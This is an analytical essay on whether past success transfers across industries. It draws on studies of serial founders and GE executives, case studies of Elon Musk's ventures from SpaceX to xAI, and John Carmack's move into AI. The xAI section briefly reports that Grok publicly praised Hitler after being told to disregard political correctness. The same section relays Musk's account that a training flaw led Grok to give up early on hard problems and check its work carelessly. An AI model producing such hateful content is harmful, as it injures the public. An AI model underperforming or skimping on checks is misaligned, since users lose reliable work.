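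Gompers and colleagues regard timing as a skill because founders who timed one company well tended to do so again. This inference is reasonable but not safe, because the pattern was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for both industry and year. They trace the pattern mainly to clusters of internet and biotechnology companies. Someone who started two internet companies during the boom would score well for timing on both, whether they had foresight or were doing the same as everyone nearby. Going public is also a generous definition of success for those years, as it includes companies that collapsed soon afterwards.

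Moves from hardware to software were common in this sample. Among founders who began in communications and electronics, 51% of later ventures were internet or computer companies, and only 37% stayed in the original industry. But the sample probably contains very few people who had built anything like a rocket or a car, since only 109 of its 9,790 founder-company pairings involve industrial companies and 19 involve energy companies. The paper's regressions also don't compare founders who changed industry with those who stayed, the comparison that matters most for a rocket builder entering AI.

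*A Market for Lemons* (2017) describes the research on founders who never raised venture capital as contradictory. One study it cites, by Toft-Kehler, Wennberg and Kim, found that founders tended to fail after a success and then succeed again.

### The cost of changing industry

Eggers and Song (2015), in *Dealing with Failure*, compared the two groups using data on founders in China and the United States. They argue that founders whose company has failed tend to blame the market and leave for another industry. These founders give up industry knowledge that might have been useful but keep the habits of strategy, planning and decision-making that may have caused the failure.

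*New Research Shows that Switching Industries is Costly for Serial Entrepreneurs*, a summary from NYU Stern, the business school where Eggers worked, reports that nearly 46% of founders in the Chinese survey and 54% of American founders with venture capital changed industry. Only 27% of the Chinese founders who had started in manufacturing stayed there. In China, the new companies of founders who moved grew 23% to 31% more slowly. In the United States, they had "an 18% lower chance" of a value-creating exit, which roughly means a sale or stock-market listing that makes money for the owners. Founders who moved did worse whether or not their previous company had succeeded.

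The American figure is ambiguous. If founders who stayed in their industry had a 40% chance, a relative fall of 18% would leave those who moved with about 33%, whereas a fall of 18 percentage points would leave them with 22%. NYU Stern doesn't give the underlying rates needed to tell which is meant. Founders also choose whether to move, so if those with weaker prospects are more likely to leave, some of the fall reflects who moves rather than the effect of moving.

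*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a larger study of a different kind, points the same way. It combined American administrative records on firms, workers and owners. The founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new companies were 45 on average when they started them, and people with earlier experience in the specific industry succeeded at much higher rates. That experience could come from a job as well as from founding a company. A 50-year-old rocket builder who starts an AI company is therefore close in age to the typical successful founder but lacks the industry experience that a machine-learning engineer would have if she left a large laboratory to start her first company.

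### What a past success might be worth after a move

A rough calculation can combine the two sets of results using odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On Lerner's figures, a first-time founder has an 18% chance of success, so the odds are 18 to 82, or 0.22. A previously successful founder has a 30% chance, so the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The ratio between them is 1.95, so a past success roughly doubles the odds. The published rates give a ratio of 1.6 if one counts founders and 2.1 if one counts companies.

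Now suppose the successful founder changes industry. If "18% lower" means a relative drop, the founder's chance of success falls from 30% to 24.6%, which is still about one and a half times a beginner's. If it means a drop of 18 percentage points, the chance falls to 12%, which is lower than a beginner's.

Both answers are too low, however, because the 30% already includes founders who moved. About 61% of second ventures in the data used by Gompers and colleagues stayed in the same broad industry and 39% did not. If those shares also hold for successful founders, and *s* is the chance of success for those who stay, the relative reading gives

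0.61*s* + 0.39 × 0.82*s* = 0.30,

so *s* is 32.3%, and founders who move have 82% of that, or 26.5%. The same method can be used with a fall of 18 points.

| Reading of "18% lower" | Taken straight off 30% | Allowing for those who had already moved |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | 24.6% | 26.5% |
| Percentage points | 12% | 19% |

A first-time founder's chance of success is 18% in Lerner's summary and 21% in the published founder-level figures. The choice between these figures determines whether a past success appears to keep most of its value after a change of industry or lose nearly all of it.

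This calculation is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different founders and define success differently. Going public is a narrower achievement than a value-creating exit, and the penalty for moving is an average over founders who had succeeded and those who had failed. The comparison with beginners may also make the famous newcomer look too promising. An investor choosing whom to back in AI would compare a rocket builder with someone who has spent ten years in machine learning, and the work of Azoulay and colleagues suggests that the machine learning specialist has a better chance than the average beginner.

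### Executives who left General Electric

Unlike founders, managers who take over an existing company inherit its staff and its problems. Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria studied 20 executives who left General Electric, an industrial group renowned for training managers, to run other companies. Workforce reports that the hiring company's share price jumped immediately in 17 of the 20 cases, and that the average gain across the group was $1.1 billion.

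The executives' later results were much more uneven. *Proof That the Right Leader Matters* (2012), a recruitment consultant's account of the study, reports that the best company beat the shareholder return expected for its industry, size and volatility by more than 60% a year, while the worst fell short by 30%. All 20 executives had trained at the same admired company, so investors could not have predicted from that training alone which of them would do well.

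Groysberg and his co-authors explain the differences by dividing managerial skill into five kinds. General management skill, such as handling money and people, transfers most easily. Strategic skill is experience with a particular task, such as cutting costs or managing rapid growth, and helps if the new company faces that task. Industry skill includes technical and regulatory knowledge. The other two are working relationships with particular colleagues and familiarity with one company's routines, which can still be useful if the new employer resembles the old one. On this account, a car executive known for cutting the cost of each vehicle might do well at an AI company that needs cheaper computing, but would have less to offer one whose researchers don't yet know which methods will work.

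The five kinds of skill are a sensible checklist for judging a move. They are less reliable as an explanation of the results, because with only 20 executives and five kinds to choose from, it is easy to find a mismatch after the fact that accounts for each failure.

Previous experience as a chief executive may not help either. Hamori (2015) found that companies performed worse financially after appointing someone who had already been a chief executive elsewhere. Hamori also describes earlier work by Elsaid, Wang and Davidson, which found that large American companies with such appointees earned lower returns on their assets and faced a higher risk of bankruptcy for up to three years. Hamori interprets the pattern using the theory of learning transfer, in which old habits can hinder new work, as they did in the laboratory studies. Alternatively, companies already in trouble may be keener to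 hire a proven chief executive. Either way, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that leadership is a single skill that works anywhere.

### When reputation produces the success

Share prices jumped after the General Electric appointments, before the executives had done anything. If the jump also made borrowing cheaper or recruitment easier, it would have improved the companies' performance regardless of how well the new chief executives managed them. Gompers and colleagues raise the same problem with founders. A new company needs engineers, suppliers and customers, but each is reluctant to commit until the others do, because the company may close and leave engineers without jobs and customers with software that nobody maintains. If all three groups believe that a founder who succeeded once will succeed again, they commit early, which makes the company more likely to succeed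 even if the founder's first success was luck.

The fame from a first success makes a second success weaker evidence of a founder's skill. In an invented example, skilled founders succeed 40% of the time and unskilled ones 20%, so a first success doubles the odds that a founder is skilled. If the resulting fame raises those rates to 45% and 30%, a second success multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because fame has helped the unskilled founders more. An observer who ignores this effect will overestimate how much the second success shows about skill.

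Gompers and colleagues found that founders whose first company was well timed tended to outperform their industry with the next one, but founders who had first outperformed their industry showed no better timing later. If a single talent produced both, each should predict the other. Gompers and colleagues think it more plausible that a well-timed first company attracted better staff and more willing customers to the second. They concede that people with good timing might also be good managers, even if good managers don't tend to have good timing.

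The data on investors is harder to interpret. Backing from a highly experienced venture capital firm, rather than a less experienced one, was associated with a higher success rate for first-time founders (20.9% against 14.3%) and for those who had failed before (25.9% against 17.7%). For previously successful founders, the rates were almost the same (32.2% against 31.6%). Two explanations fit these figures equally well. These founders may have been skilled enough to need no help, or their names may already have attracted everything that a well-connected investor could have provided.

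Venture capital firms did not pay more for shares in companies started by previously successful founders, even though those companies did better, which is evidence against the idea that investors are simply dazzled by a founder's record. Gompers and colleagues could not explain why these founders don't get a higher price, but suggest that the founders may get better terms in other ways. They also found little sign that successful founders did better because they were richer. A rich founder could afford to put off raising outside money, but these founders raised it when their companies were younger.

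*Startups and Stanford University* (2017) suggests that trust in successful founders may bias how much investors put into a company and how much they think it is worth, but its evidence is mixed. The paper covers 1,071 people who founded more than one company, in a sample of start-ups with links to Stanford. The average amount raised rose from $28 million for these founders' first companies to $58 million for their fourth. Among companies that other firms bought, the average price fell over the same sequence from $739 million to $232 million, as would be expected if investors had trusted the founders more than their results justified. But among companies that went public, the average value at listing rose from $489 million to $814 million. At most 126 people in the sample had founded four or more companies, so a few unusual deals could have produced either trend.

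Gompers and colleagues conclude that skill and reputation both contribute, and that reputation magnifies any difference in skill. How much each contributes is unknown. Measuring this would require comparing founders of equal ability but unequal fame, such as people who worked together on the same successful product when the press noticed only some of them. Separating the two effects is hardest for the best-known leaders, such as Musk, because nearly all the engineers, suppliers and investors who come to their new companies have already heard of the old ones.

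## Elon Musk's record in rockets, cars, software and AI

Elon Musk often comes up in public arguments about whether engineering authority carries over to AI. He was a programmer before he built rockets or cars, so he doesn't quite fit the usual picture of a hardware engineer who moves into software.

### A programmer first

In 1995 Musk and his brother Kimbal founded Zip2, which supplied newspapers with online maps and business directories. Musk wrote much of the early code. According to Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, the trained engineers Zip2 later hired rewrote most of it in far fewer lines. The computer maker Compaq bought the company in 1999 for about $300 million, and Musk started an online bank, X.com, which merged with a rival in 2000 and became PayPal. As chief executive, Musk wanted to move the service to Microsoft Windows, which many of its engineers opposed. The board replaced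 him within months, partly because of this plan.

Musk therefore had contributory expertise in the software of the 1990s, even if better programmers tidied up his code. But a service like Zip2 ran on a handful of machines, while Twitter by 2022 consisted of more than a thousand programs that called one another. Modern machine learning took off only after 2012, when Musk had been running a rocket company for ten years.

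### Rockets and cars

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and made himself its chief engineer. Its first three rockets failed. Before the second launch, in 2007, his engineers had ranked fuel sloshing in the tank eleventh on a list of risks, and Musk chose to fly without the baffles that would have damped it. Sloshing then sent the rocket out of control, as Walter Isaacson recounts in his 2023 biography. The fourth rocket reached orbit in 2008, and in 2015 SpaceX landed the first stage of a larger rocket, the Falcon 9. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing the Falcon 9 would have cost about $4 billion by the agency's traditional methods, or $1.7 billion by more commercial ones. SpaceX had spent about $300 million.

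Musk began as Tesla's main investor and became its chief executive in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Vance's biography, describes how Musk insisted on an aluminium body for the Model S, although American carmakers had almost no experience of making one and Tesla staff repeatedly tried to talk him out of it. Staff then had to work out how to press and paint the metal. The car sold well, and the magazine Consumer Reports gave it 99 points out of 100 in 2013. For the Model 3, Musk ordered a heavily automated factory, but production fell far behind, and in 2018 he wrote that the excessive automation had been his mistake.

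### What engineers say he knows

Kevin Watson, who used to work at SpaceX, told Vance that Musk understood the physics of rockets "like nobody else" and could work out orbits in his head. Garrett Reisman, a former SpaceX director, was struck by the range of Musk's knowledge, from obscure points of software to welding unusual alloys. Kevin Brogan, another early engineer, at first thought Musk's questions were a test, but then realised that Musk was trying to learn and would keep asking until he knew 90% of what the engineer knew. All three had a reason to be generous, since their own reputations rest partly on SpaceX's.

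Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who campaigns for missions to Mars, gives a more useful account because it describes Musk at two dates. Zubrin says Musk knew nothing about rockets in 2001 and knew everything about them in detail by 2007. Zubrin needs SpaceX to succeed if anyone is to reach Mars in his lifetime, but someone who only wanted to flatter Musk would have left out his early ignorance.

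The best-documented example of Musk's judgment concerns an actuator, a part that helped steer the upper stage of SpaceX's first rocket. A supplier quoted $120,000. Musk told the engineer Steve Davis that it was no more complicated than a garage door opener and gave him $5,000 to make one. Davis spent nine months on it and produced one for $3,900. If his time cost SpaceX $100,000 a year, the first actuator cost about $79,000 in total, still well below the supplier's quote. Musk was right about what was possible, though it was Davis who designed the part.

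Some witnesses are much less impressed. In a later collection of readers' comments, Alexander quotes an engineer at one of Detroit's big carmakers who had seen disassembled Teslas laid out beside rival vehicles. The engineer found their structures inefficient, their dimensions erratic and their durability poor, and thought Musk's real talent was winning over investors and customers. Working for a competitor may have biased the engineer, but any carmaker could repeat the physical comparison. However, it is evidence about Tesla's cars rather than Musk's knowledge. Other readers distrust praise from employees of a famously vain boss, and one asks why no video shows him lecturing unscripted on a technical subject.

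Max Levchin's account of Musk's technical knowledge is the hardest to dismiss, because he sided against Musk at PayPal, told Isaacson about several of Musk's decisions that he considered stupid, and is too rich to need his favour. Levchin recalls that when his engineers were struggling with an Oracle database, Musk, whose background was in Windows, looked in, gave a precise answer and left. The engineers checked the manuals and found that he was right. However, this is only one answer, recalled some 20 years later.

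The testimony makes it very likely that Musk learned rocketry well enough to argue with specialists and sometimes overrule them sensibly, but almost none of it is about machine learning. One reader had heard secondhand that he went into engineering details at SpaceX much less after he bought Twitter.

### Tesla's cameras

Most companies that build self-driving cars equip them with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Musk decided that Tesla would use cameras alone. He called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and in 2021 Tesla began leaving radar out of new cars. He argued that people drive by sight, so a good enough neural network could too. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, publicly defended the choice, saying that radar readings were noisy and that the software had to select which sensor to use when their readings conflicted. Other Tesla engineers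 objected, according to press reports and Isaacson. Tesla's staff then had to train networks to estimate distance and speed from video.

Tesla sells the resulting system to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and the driver must stay ready to take over. The company also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, which began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising in each car. The service grew quickly once Tesla started removing these employees. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and 1 million six weeks later (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By 2 December it claimed 10 million autonomous miles, and an outside tracker counted more than 1,300 vehicles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*,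 notes that Tesla did not make clear whether the 10 million miles included supervised trips.

The July figure proved very little about safety. Live in the Future, a small website, used a rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, which works out to about 1.06 crashes in 380,000 miles. If crashes happen independently, a fleet only as safe as ordinary drivers would have a 35% chance (*e*<sup>−1.06</sup>) of having none over that distance. The site calculated that Tesla needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that its fleet was safer than human drivers.

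Tesla soon passed that mark. Its first driverless safety report covered 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October, with no injuries and no airbags deployed, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically written Chinese news item. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. If nine are expected, the chance of having none is about 1 in 8,000. If the report is complete, Tesla's driverless cars were almost certainly better than average drivers at avoiding injuries, at least in the areas and at the hours Tesla chose.

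It is unclear whether Tesla's cars are as safe as those of Waymo, the Google sister company that uses lidar and leads the American market. Live in the Future gives Waymo's rate as 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. A record of no injury crashes over 3.1 million miles is compatible with that rate, but also with any rate up to about 0.97, more than twice as high. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites much more evidence for Waymo, a company report on 220 million driverless miles that found 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, doubts that cameras alone can match this, though he has a rival product to sell.

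Musk declared in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after a chart showed Tesla covering 438,000 driverless miles a week in Austin and Waymo 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that the chart compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's average for April to June. Nationwide, Waymo had averaged 3.9 million miles a week, seven times Tesla's best.

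Other records look worse for Tesla than its injury figures. While employees still rode in the taxis, the fleet crashed several times as often as human drivers. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) put the ratio at about eight counting only the human crashes that police record, four on Tesla's own benchmark, and three and a half including unreported bumps. Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that the four crashes in driverless service happened at no more than about 8 km/h, and that both injury crashes happened in faster tests with a driver aboard.

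The system in privately owned cars looks worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's reading of Tesla's reports and federal data, counts 950 crashes with airbags deployed from January to September and argues that crashes are rising faster than miles driven. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further deaths found in federal files, but so much is blacked out that a reader cannot tell what the software did. A system may be switched on during a crash without having caused it. Owners also drive on many more kinds of road than the taxis do, so both records may be accurate.

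Independent researchers have had little data on driverless cars. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that the institute could assess only Waymo's crash rate in July because other companies did not publish their driverless mileage. Tesla has since begun to publish its mileage, so outsiders can now try to assess its crash rate too.

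Musk was right that cars with only cameras could carry paying passengers without a driver, which many specialists had doubted. Nobody has yet shown that they match cars with lidar. But he misjudged the hardware camera-only cars would need. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, he said at a recent shareholder meeting that a design fault left the HW3 computer, fitted to about 4 million Teslas, with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth instead of a third.

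### Why Twitter was slow

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff within days. On 13 November he apologised for Twitter being slow in many countries and blamed this on the app making more than 1,000 badly batched remote procedure calls to show the home page. A remote procedure call is a request from one program to another, usually on a different computer, to do some work and send back the result. Batching combines several requests into one message so that fewer messages are needed.

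Eric Frohnhoefer, who had worked on Twitter's Android app for about six years, replied publicly that Musk's claim was wrong. Musk asked him for the right number and what he had done to fix the problem. Frohnhoefer attributed the problem instead to features that few people used, years of postponed maintenance and time spent waiting for the network. The next day, Musk announced that Frohnhoefer was fired. Sasha Solomon, who led work on the system through which the app requested its data, also lost her job after criticising Musk.

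Musk said that several Twitter engineers had independently told him the figure was about 1,200, which matched the number of separate services inside Twitter. The two sides were probably counting different things. When someone opens the app, the phone sends a few requests to a data centre, and each can set off hundreds of calls between servers. Musk may well have had a correct number for the calls between servers and attributed it to the phone.

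The distinction matters because Musk also said that the page took about two seconds to load in the United States and 20 in India. Calls between servers in the same building take equally long wherever the user is, so they cannot explain the difference. Calls from the phone could, but a round trip from India to an American data centre takes roughly a fifth of a second, so 1,000 of them one after another would take more than three minutes. Musk's figures therefore fit his diagnosis only if many of the calls ran at once. Frohnhoefer's third cause, waiting for the network, fits them better, though he was defending his own team's work and gave no measurements in the exchange.

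Musk then said that Twitter needed fewer than 20% of its services and that he would switch off much of what he called bloatware. Some users soon reported that they could not get login codes by text message, but nobody outside the company could confirm a connection. No independent engineer measured the app's speed before and after his changes, so the public cannot tell whether they made it faster.

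Musk's defenders have a better case on staffing. Many former Twitter employees expected the service to collapse without them. Musk had cut the workforce by about 80% by April 2023, and Twitter suffered several outages but kept running, so he was evidently right that it could operate with far fewer people. But this was a management decision, and he could be right about it and still be wrong about a technical question, such as why a page loaded slowly in India.

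### Very old people in the Social Security records

In early 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a team President Trump had set up to cut federal spending. Its members gained access to records at the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. In February Musk said the records included people about 150 years old. He then posted a table counting, by age, the people whose death field was set to "false", and joked that vampires might be collecting benefits. The table showed more than 20 million people aged 100 or older.

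The table counted people who had once received a Social Security number and for whom the agency had no recorded death, and the count was probably accurate. Lee Dudek, the agency's acting commissioner, explained that these people were not necessarily receiving benefits. His correction is more credible because he owed his promotion to his cooperation with DOGE and had little reason to embarrass Musk.

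The agency's inspector general, who audits it independently, had already reported in July 2023 that 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier had no date of death on file. About 44,000 of them, or 0.23%, were receiving payments, and some of those were certainly alive. Most of the rest had died decades earlier, before states reported deaths electronically. The agency had declined to correct the records because doing so would cost millions of dollars and save little. It also automatically stopped payments at age 115.

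Comparing the table with the list of people being paid would have shown the mistake in an afternoon. DOGE's staff had extracted the figures, but either nobody made that comparison or Musk posted without waiting for it. The records did have a fault, and the inspector general had warned that criminals could misuse dead people's numbers. DOGE later announced that the agency had marked about 12 million of the oldest entries as deceased. But Musk's suggestion that the government was paying these people was wrong by a factor of several hundred.

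Some of his critics also overreached. Programmers on social media attributed the 150-year-olds to COBOL, the agency's old programming language, which they said replaces a missing birth date with one in 1875. That would have produced one large spike at about 150, but the table showed more than 3 million people in each ten-year group from 110 to 149, as one would expect if the agency had never recorded their deaths.

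### xAI and Grok

Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 with researchers from laboratories such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. xAI absorbed X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX, a public company, now launches rockets, runs a social network and trains AI models through an arm called SpaceXAI.

xAI's clearest success has been in construction. The company says it built its first large data centre, Colossus in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024, with 100,000 of the graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models. Jensen Huang called the speed unmatched, though his company, Nvidia, had sold Musk the processors. xAI gained some of that speed by running gas turbines on the site before it had air-pollution permits for them, to the detriment of people living nearby.

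A competitor's willingness to pay for SpaceX's computing is better outside evidence of the quality of its data centres. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports, citing SpaceX's filings with the American securities regulator, that the company's second site, Colossus II, also supplies computing to Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic would be unlikely to rely on a badly built data centre. The deal also suggests that SpaceX had more capacity than its own researchers could put to better use.

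The models themselves took longer to become competitive. In May 2026 Grok 4.3 ranked only 17th on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, according to *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). Three months later Grok 4.6 had almost caught up with the leaders.

| Model | Intelligence index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 63 |
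| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 62 |
| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 61 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 60 |

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) records a gain of 23 points over Grok 4.3. It also ranks Grok 4.6 behind only Claude Opus 5 in a test of professional tasks, though its margin of error overlaps Fable's. Musk wrote that the model was "objectively" first when intelligence, speed and cost were considered together. The tests support the weaker claim that no model that scored as well was cheaper than Grok 4.6, at $0.84 per task. Whether that makes it first depends on how much a buyer cares about a two-point difference on the index.

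It is hard to establish how much Musk contributed to this improvement. He supplied the money and the data centres, and in June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers, for $60 billion in shares. 第一财经 reports that some people in the industry credit that purchase with the improvement. The timing fits that view, since Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first model the company trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). If they are right, Musk's contribution was to recognise what his company lacked and buy it. That skill is valuable, but it is much closer to referred discrimination than to knowing how to train a model.

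Musk now discusses training in some detail. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) summarises the technical reason he gave in September for delaying Grok 4.7. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Musk said SpaceXAI had probably subtracted too much from the score for long answers, so the model learned to give up early on hard problems and check its work carelessly. The diagnosis is sensible, but a listener can't tell whether Musk made it himself or repeated what his researchers had told him. Interactional expertise would be enough for either.

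One attempt to apply SpaceX's engineering skill to AI is still under way. Engineers who had written software for its Starlink satellites and Starship rocket helped rewrite the programs that train and run Grok, according to 新智元. Their experience may suit the work, because rocket software must be fast and reliable. The first model trained with the new programs, Grok 4.8, was still in beta testing in early December. Musk said in November that it was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released since the August tests.

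Test scores do not reflect every decision a chatbot's owner makes. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts after xAI had instructed it not to worry about offending politically correct people. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was too liberal. The company apologised and removed the instructions.

### Building and reading

| Episode | Musk's decision | The staff's part | Result | Outside judgment |
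|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's cameras | No lidar or radar | Trained networks to judge distance from video | Driverless taxis in several cities, years later than he had promised | Insurers' institute lacked the mileage to assess Tesla in July 2026 |
| Twitter | Blamed over 1,000 calls by the app | Disputed the cause; he fired those who did so publicly | No published evidence of a cure | None that measured the app |
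| Social Security | Suggested that the dead were drawing benefits | DOGE extracted the table; agency staff explained it | A correction within days | The inspector general's 2023 audit contradicts him |
| xAI | Built very large data centres, bought Cursor | Built the sites and trained the models | Level with OpenAI in August 2026 | Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4.6 at 61, two points below the leader |

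Musk did better in the two episodes where his company had to build something than in the two where he had to understand a system that other people had made. This may be because physical limits can be worked out from general principles, whereas the contents of a database depend on what its owners once decided. Someone who knows the price of metal and the force on a part can estimate what an actuator ought to cost, but he can't use physics to work out why a clerk in 1965 left a field blank. Alexander suggests instead that Musk is exceptional at reasoning about physical laws and merely bright about "horrible fuzzy messes". That explanation may fit less well, because there is nothing fuzzy about a database.

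Twitter's move out of a data centre in Sacramento illustrates the difference. In December 2022 the company's managers told Musk that moving the servers would take six to nine months. He drove there with a few relatives and employees, began unplugging machines and had most of them moved within weeks. This was a remarkable feat of logistics, but the service was then unstable for about two months because its code contained some 70,000 references to Sacramento that nobody had told him about. Musk admitted to Isaacson that the shutdown had been a mistake.

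The pattern has exceptions. In Levchin's story, Musk immediately and correctly diagnosed a fault in a database he did not know. The Model 3 factory and the HW3 computer were both projects to build something, and both went wrong. Four famous episodes are also a poor sample, since a correct remark about a slow app would never have made the news.

The time Musk had to learn each field may explain his uneven record as much as the type of task does. He had six years to learn from failures before a SpaceX rocket reached orbit, and the engineers around him could settle an argument with a test. He made public claims about Twitter's code about two weeks after buying the company, and about Social Security within a month of Trump's inauguration. At Twitter, he also fired people who corrected him. If he had studied Twitter's software for six years, as he studied rockets, he might have understood it just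 as well. There is therefore good evidence that his first impressions of large software systems are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that he is permanently unable to understand them.

### "Experts doubted him before"

Musk's defenders reply that specialists also dismissed SpaceX and Tesla, and were wrong. In 2013 Richard Bowles, an executive at the European launch company Arianespace, said that SpaceX seemed to be selling a dream, but SpaceX went on to take much of Arianespace's market. J.B. Straubel, Tesla's former technology chief, recalls that people considered electric cars the worst business opportunity on the planet.

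But some experts backed Musk. NASA put $278 million into SpaceX in 2006, before it had reached orbit. Tom Mueller, an experienced engine designer who had turned down other space entrepreneurs because their ideas seemed mad, joined after talking with Musk for hours. The doubters also had good reasons. The billionaire Andrew Beal had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a private rocket company that closed without a launch, and the electric car company Better Place raised about ten times as much as Tesla and then collapsed.

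A hypothetical example shows why being doubted is still a bad sign. Suppose 10 of 100 ambitious ventures will succeed, and experts dismiss 6 of those 10 and 81 of the 90 that will fail. People will talk for decades about the six successes that experts dismissed. Yet only 6 of the 87 dismissed ventures succeed, or 7%, compared with 4 of the other 13, or 31%.

Because Musk has proved doubters wrong about both rockets and electric cars, he deserves better odds than the 7% for a random member of such a group the next time he is told that a machine can't be built at a certain price. Critics of camera-only driving should give this argument some weight, since they were also predicting what engineers could not do, and the driverless Teslas in Austin have partly refuted them.

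Musk's record in rockets carries no weight in the disputes over Twitter and Social Security. Bowles was guessing about a rocket that did not yet exist, and Musk could answer him by building it. Frohnhoefer, however, was describing an app he had worked on for six years, and Dudek was describing his own agency's files. They may have had motives to mislead, but anyone with access to the app or the files could check their claims.

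## Other engineers and founders who moved into AI

Musk's companies employ so many people that outsiders can rarely tell what he contributed himself. Three other careers can be compared with his. John Carmack programmed video games before he started a small AI laboratory, and he learned AI mostly from papers. Jeff Hawkins invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and studied the brain at research organisations he founded. Demis Hassabis designed games and took a doctorate in neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google.

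### John Carmack

Carmack co-founded id Software in 1991 and wrote the engines for Doom and Quake, the programs that drew the scenes and ran the action fast enough for ordinary home computers. Few people doubt his expertise in programming. In 2000 he founded Armadillo Aerospace, moving from software to rockets as Musk did two years later.

Armadillo did well at first for such a small company. It won a $350,000 NASA prize in 2008 for a craft that could take off, hover and land like a lunar lander. A year later it came second to Masten Space Systems in a harder round and won another $500,000, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Lunar Lander Challenge Awards*. The NASA manager responsible for the contest, who knew the field but also had reason to promote the event, said the companies had flown reusable vehicles with surprising precision and "at a much lower cost than many thought possible".

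The company then stalled. Carmack turned down contract work in 2011 to develop his own vehicles, and in January 2013 one of them crashed because its parachute failed to open, as SpaceNews reported. That August he put Armadillo into "hibernation". He said hiring more full-time staff had backfired because they got bogged down in planning and reviews, and that the team had repeated NASA's mistakes in choosing materials (Engadget's *John Carmack says Armadillo Aerospace is in 'hibernation' following setbacks* (2013)). He had also spent all the money he was willing to risk. The Register's *Carmack blows 'crazy money' on hibernating Armadillo* (2013) put his spending at just over $1 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the Falcon 9 cost SpaceX. Comparing him with Musk therefore shows at least as much about money as about skill.

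Virtual reality suited Carmack better than rocketry because it was much closer to his earlier work, which made it a case of near transfer. He became chief technology officer of the headset maker Oculus in 2013, and Facebook bought the company for $2 billion the next year. A headset has to redraw the scene almost instantly when the wearer's head moves, or the wearer may feel sick, and Carmack had spent 20 years making graphics fast.

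In *John Carmack's 'Different Path' to Artificial General Intelligence*, an early 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, Carmack explained how he learned AI. He had read some of the classic books as a teenager but had not kept up. Around 2018 he spent a week alone with a computer and reference works, rebuilding the field's basic methods until he could have "a serious conversation with a researcher". OpenAI's leaders tried to recruit him soon afterwards, although he said he was not an expert in machine learning. He asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, what to read, and worked through a list of about 40 papers.

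By Collins and Evans's standards, reading alone would not have given Carmack interactional expertise, though it helped that a leading researcher had chosen the papers and that Carmack also wrote programs. But he then chose to work largely alone. OVR News reported that when he stepped back from Oculus in 2019, he said he would study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to learn any task a person can, from home in "Victorian Gentleman Scientist style". He founded Keen Technologies and raised $20 million for it in 2022.

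In the 2023 interview, Carmack gave a 60% chance that by 2030 a computer would show signs of intelligence and consciousness that most people would recognise as roughly human. He expected the program to need only a few tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. He argued that a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he attributed about 40 megabytes of that to the brain.

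Carmack's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. At 40 characters a line, 30,000 lines come to 1.2 megabytes, and the brain's share of DNA could hold a program more than 30 times as long. Carmack allows for this by saying that DNA is loosely coded. A bigger problem is that a short program can still be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the one he has in mind.

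He was much more modest about his own prospects. He put his chance of success at a couple of percent and said of his investors' $20 million, "It might pan out, it probably won't." Keen had not produced a breakthrough by late 2026, but he had told people to expect that, so it doesn't count against his judgment.

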